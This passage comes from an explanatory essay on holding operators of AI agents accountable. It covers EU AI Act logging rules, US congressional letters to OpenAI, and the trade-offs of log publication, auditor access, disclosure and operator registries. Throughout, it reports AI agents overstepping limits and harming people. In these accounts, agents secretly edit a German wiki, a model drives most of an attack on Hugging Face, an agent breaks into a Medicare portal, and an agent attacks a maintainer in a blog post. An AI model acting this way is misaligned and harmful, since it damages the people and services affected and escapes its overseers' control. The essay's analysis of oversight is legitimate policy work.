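The EU AI Act gives some authorities that kind of power, but mainly over systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, to keep the resulting logs. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 21 lets an authority obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but a wiki's editors have no such right.

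These duties have not yet taken effect. EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Most agents that post in public would fall outside them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, policing, border control and the courts, but not editing encyclopedias, submitting code or taking part in forums. The list also includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so an agent built to argue for a candidate online would probably qualify. A general-purpose agent that got into a political argument might not, because the classification depends largely on the intended purpose.

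Article 26 would probably not bind the volunteer even if his agent were high-risk, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because a wrong date on a wiki can easily go uncorrected for longer. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's review of its tests goes back to November 2025, some eleven months before the hearing. A company that had deleted its logs after six months could not have looked back that far.

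Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives the time limits as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases, though Article 55 itself says only "without undue delay". The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki but would not say when. These reports go to the authorities, so the wiki's moderator and the public would not necessarily receive any information, let alone a log.

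### What American lawmakers asked for

According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the DseWiki incident. Several members of Congress have asked the company about its agents, with little visible result.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. He promised hearings if his party, then in the minority, won the House of Representatives in November.

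Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had a stronger position. In a letter of 9 September, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to provide records of its policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. A spokesperson replied to both by pointing to the company's own investigation and published report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*.

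According to these accounts, the lawmakers asked for answers, documents and information, but not specifically for the agents' raw logs. Hawley's "documents" could include some logs. It is unclear whether OpenAI met his deadline. A senator's letter does not by itself compel an answer, unlike a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce evidence.

Hawley's focus on how the company handled the incident was sensible, because METR's investigation had not determined when OpenAI learned of its agents' behaviour, and the agents' logs might not reveal it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his further complaint that the investigators could not query the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity. A transcript records what a model did in one situation. An investigator could test what had influenced the model by running it again with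 a changed instruction, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

### Full publication, auditors or disclosure after an incident

There are good reasons not to make every log public. A log of the volunteer's agent may contain his private messages, and publishing a log can also help attackers. If OpenAI had published its Medicare transcript in August, anyone could have learned from it how to break into a portal that stayed online for another month. That was a reason to tell the agency before the public, but it could not justify telling nobody.

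Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing access. A transcript can reveal an operator's prompts, a company's tools or an unreleased model's reasoning, which competitors might copy. But an auditor or regulator with a duty of confidentiality can read it without passing it on. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | Likely effect in the Medicare case |
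|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | People whom the operator would never have thought to ask can check the log | It exposes private data and vulnerabilities, and few people will read much of it | Attackers could have copied the method before the agency closed the gap |
| Access for vetted auditors | Auditors can read full transcripts in confidence | They are few, and they may depend on the company's goodwill | Auditors might have found the breach before August, if they had searched for it |
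| Disclosure after an incident | The people affected get the relevant part of the log | The operator must first notice the incident and admit it | The agency learned what had happened after 83 days |

Even METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because OpenAI set the terms. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, says that such groups have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to keep it. A legal right of access would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Australia's planned regulator is meant to evaluate models independently, but it is not yet clear whether it will be able to demand transcripts.

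Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness. After Reuters reported on DseWiki, OpenAI said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. By 18 September it was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer limit would have expired on 28 August, almost two weeks before the e-mail to Services Australia. But OpenAI decides which incidents are ready, and it can change the rule.

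Combining arrangements seems better than relying on any one of them. For public contributions, operators could publish short entries and keep the full transcripts for an auditor with a right to see them. If an agent harmed somebody, the operator would have to notify that person promptly and provide the relevant records.

Stricter accountability could also give operators a reason to log less, since a detailed log may be the best evidence against them. Australia's proposals address part of this problem. HeadTopics reports that companies are expected to receive some protection from penalties if they report in time, which encourages them to disclose what they find. But a company that keeps no log may find nothing, so the protection works best alongside a duty to keep records.

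### When nobody knows who the operator is

All these arrangements depend on having an identifiable person to question. When an agent attacked matplotlib's maintainer in a blog post, its operator contacted the maintainer but stayed anonymous. The project could reject the agent's code, but it could not question the operator in any forum that required answers, and a court could not have ordered the operator to pay damages without knowing who that was.

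A court or the police can sometimes find an operator through companies that have dealt with him. The website may have a network address that leads to a hosting company, and the company that serves the model may have a customer's name and payment details. Each step depends on whether the records were kept long enough, and they may be in several countries. The trail can end at a proxy, and if the operator runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there is no model provider who can identify him.

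Identification can be difficult even inside a known organisation. Infosecurity Magazine warns that actions are hard to attribute when agents use shared accounts or borrowed credentials. It recommends giving every agent its own identity, a named owner and a record of who approved it. The owner then has to answer for the agent even if a colleague wrote the prompt.

Identifying the operator may not establish that he is guilty, because many crimes require intent or knowledge. He could say he asked for public health data and never expected a break-in. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded". One option under consideration there is an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. This would avoid some of the difficulty of proving intent, but prosecutors would still have to identify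 a defendant.

For most edits, a confirmed link to an established account under a pseudonym, as with Wikipedia's approved bots, is enough because it gives administrators somebody to question and block. Forcing every operator to publish a legal name would go too far, since Wikipedia protects its editors' anonymity and some people have good reason to fear exposure. TomWikiAssist stated its operator's name, but the name was unconfirmed, which gave editors less than a confirmed pseudonym would have.

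A pseudonym does not identify the person responsible for a serious intrusion. A registry could verify each operator's identity, give the agent a public number and disclose the operator's name only to a court or regulator, as a number plate identifies a car's owner to the police but not to other drivers. The wiki would store the number with each edit. The registry would need strong protection against theft and misuse. Operators who wanted to hide would not register, and a wiki could turn away unregistered agents only if it could recognise them.

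Lawmakers could hold hosting companies and model providers responsible for customers they cannot identify. The companies would then have a strong reason to keep good records, but they would also collect more information about every customer, including the great majority who do no harm. Such a law would not cover someone who downloaded a model and ran it at home. If that person's agent damages a wiki and the trail ends at a proxy, the editors can undo the edits and block the account, but nobody compensates them for the work.
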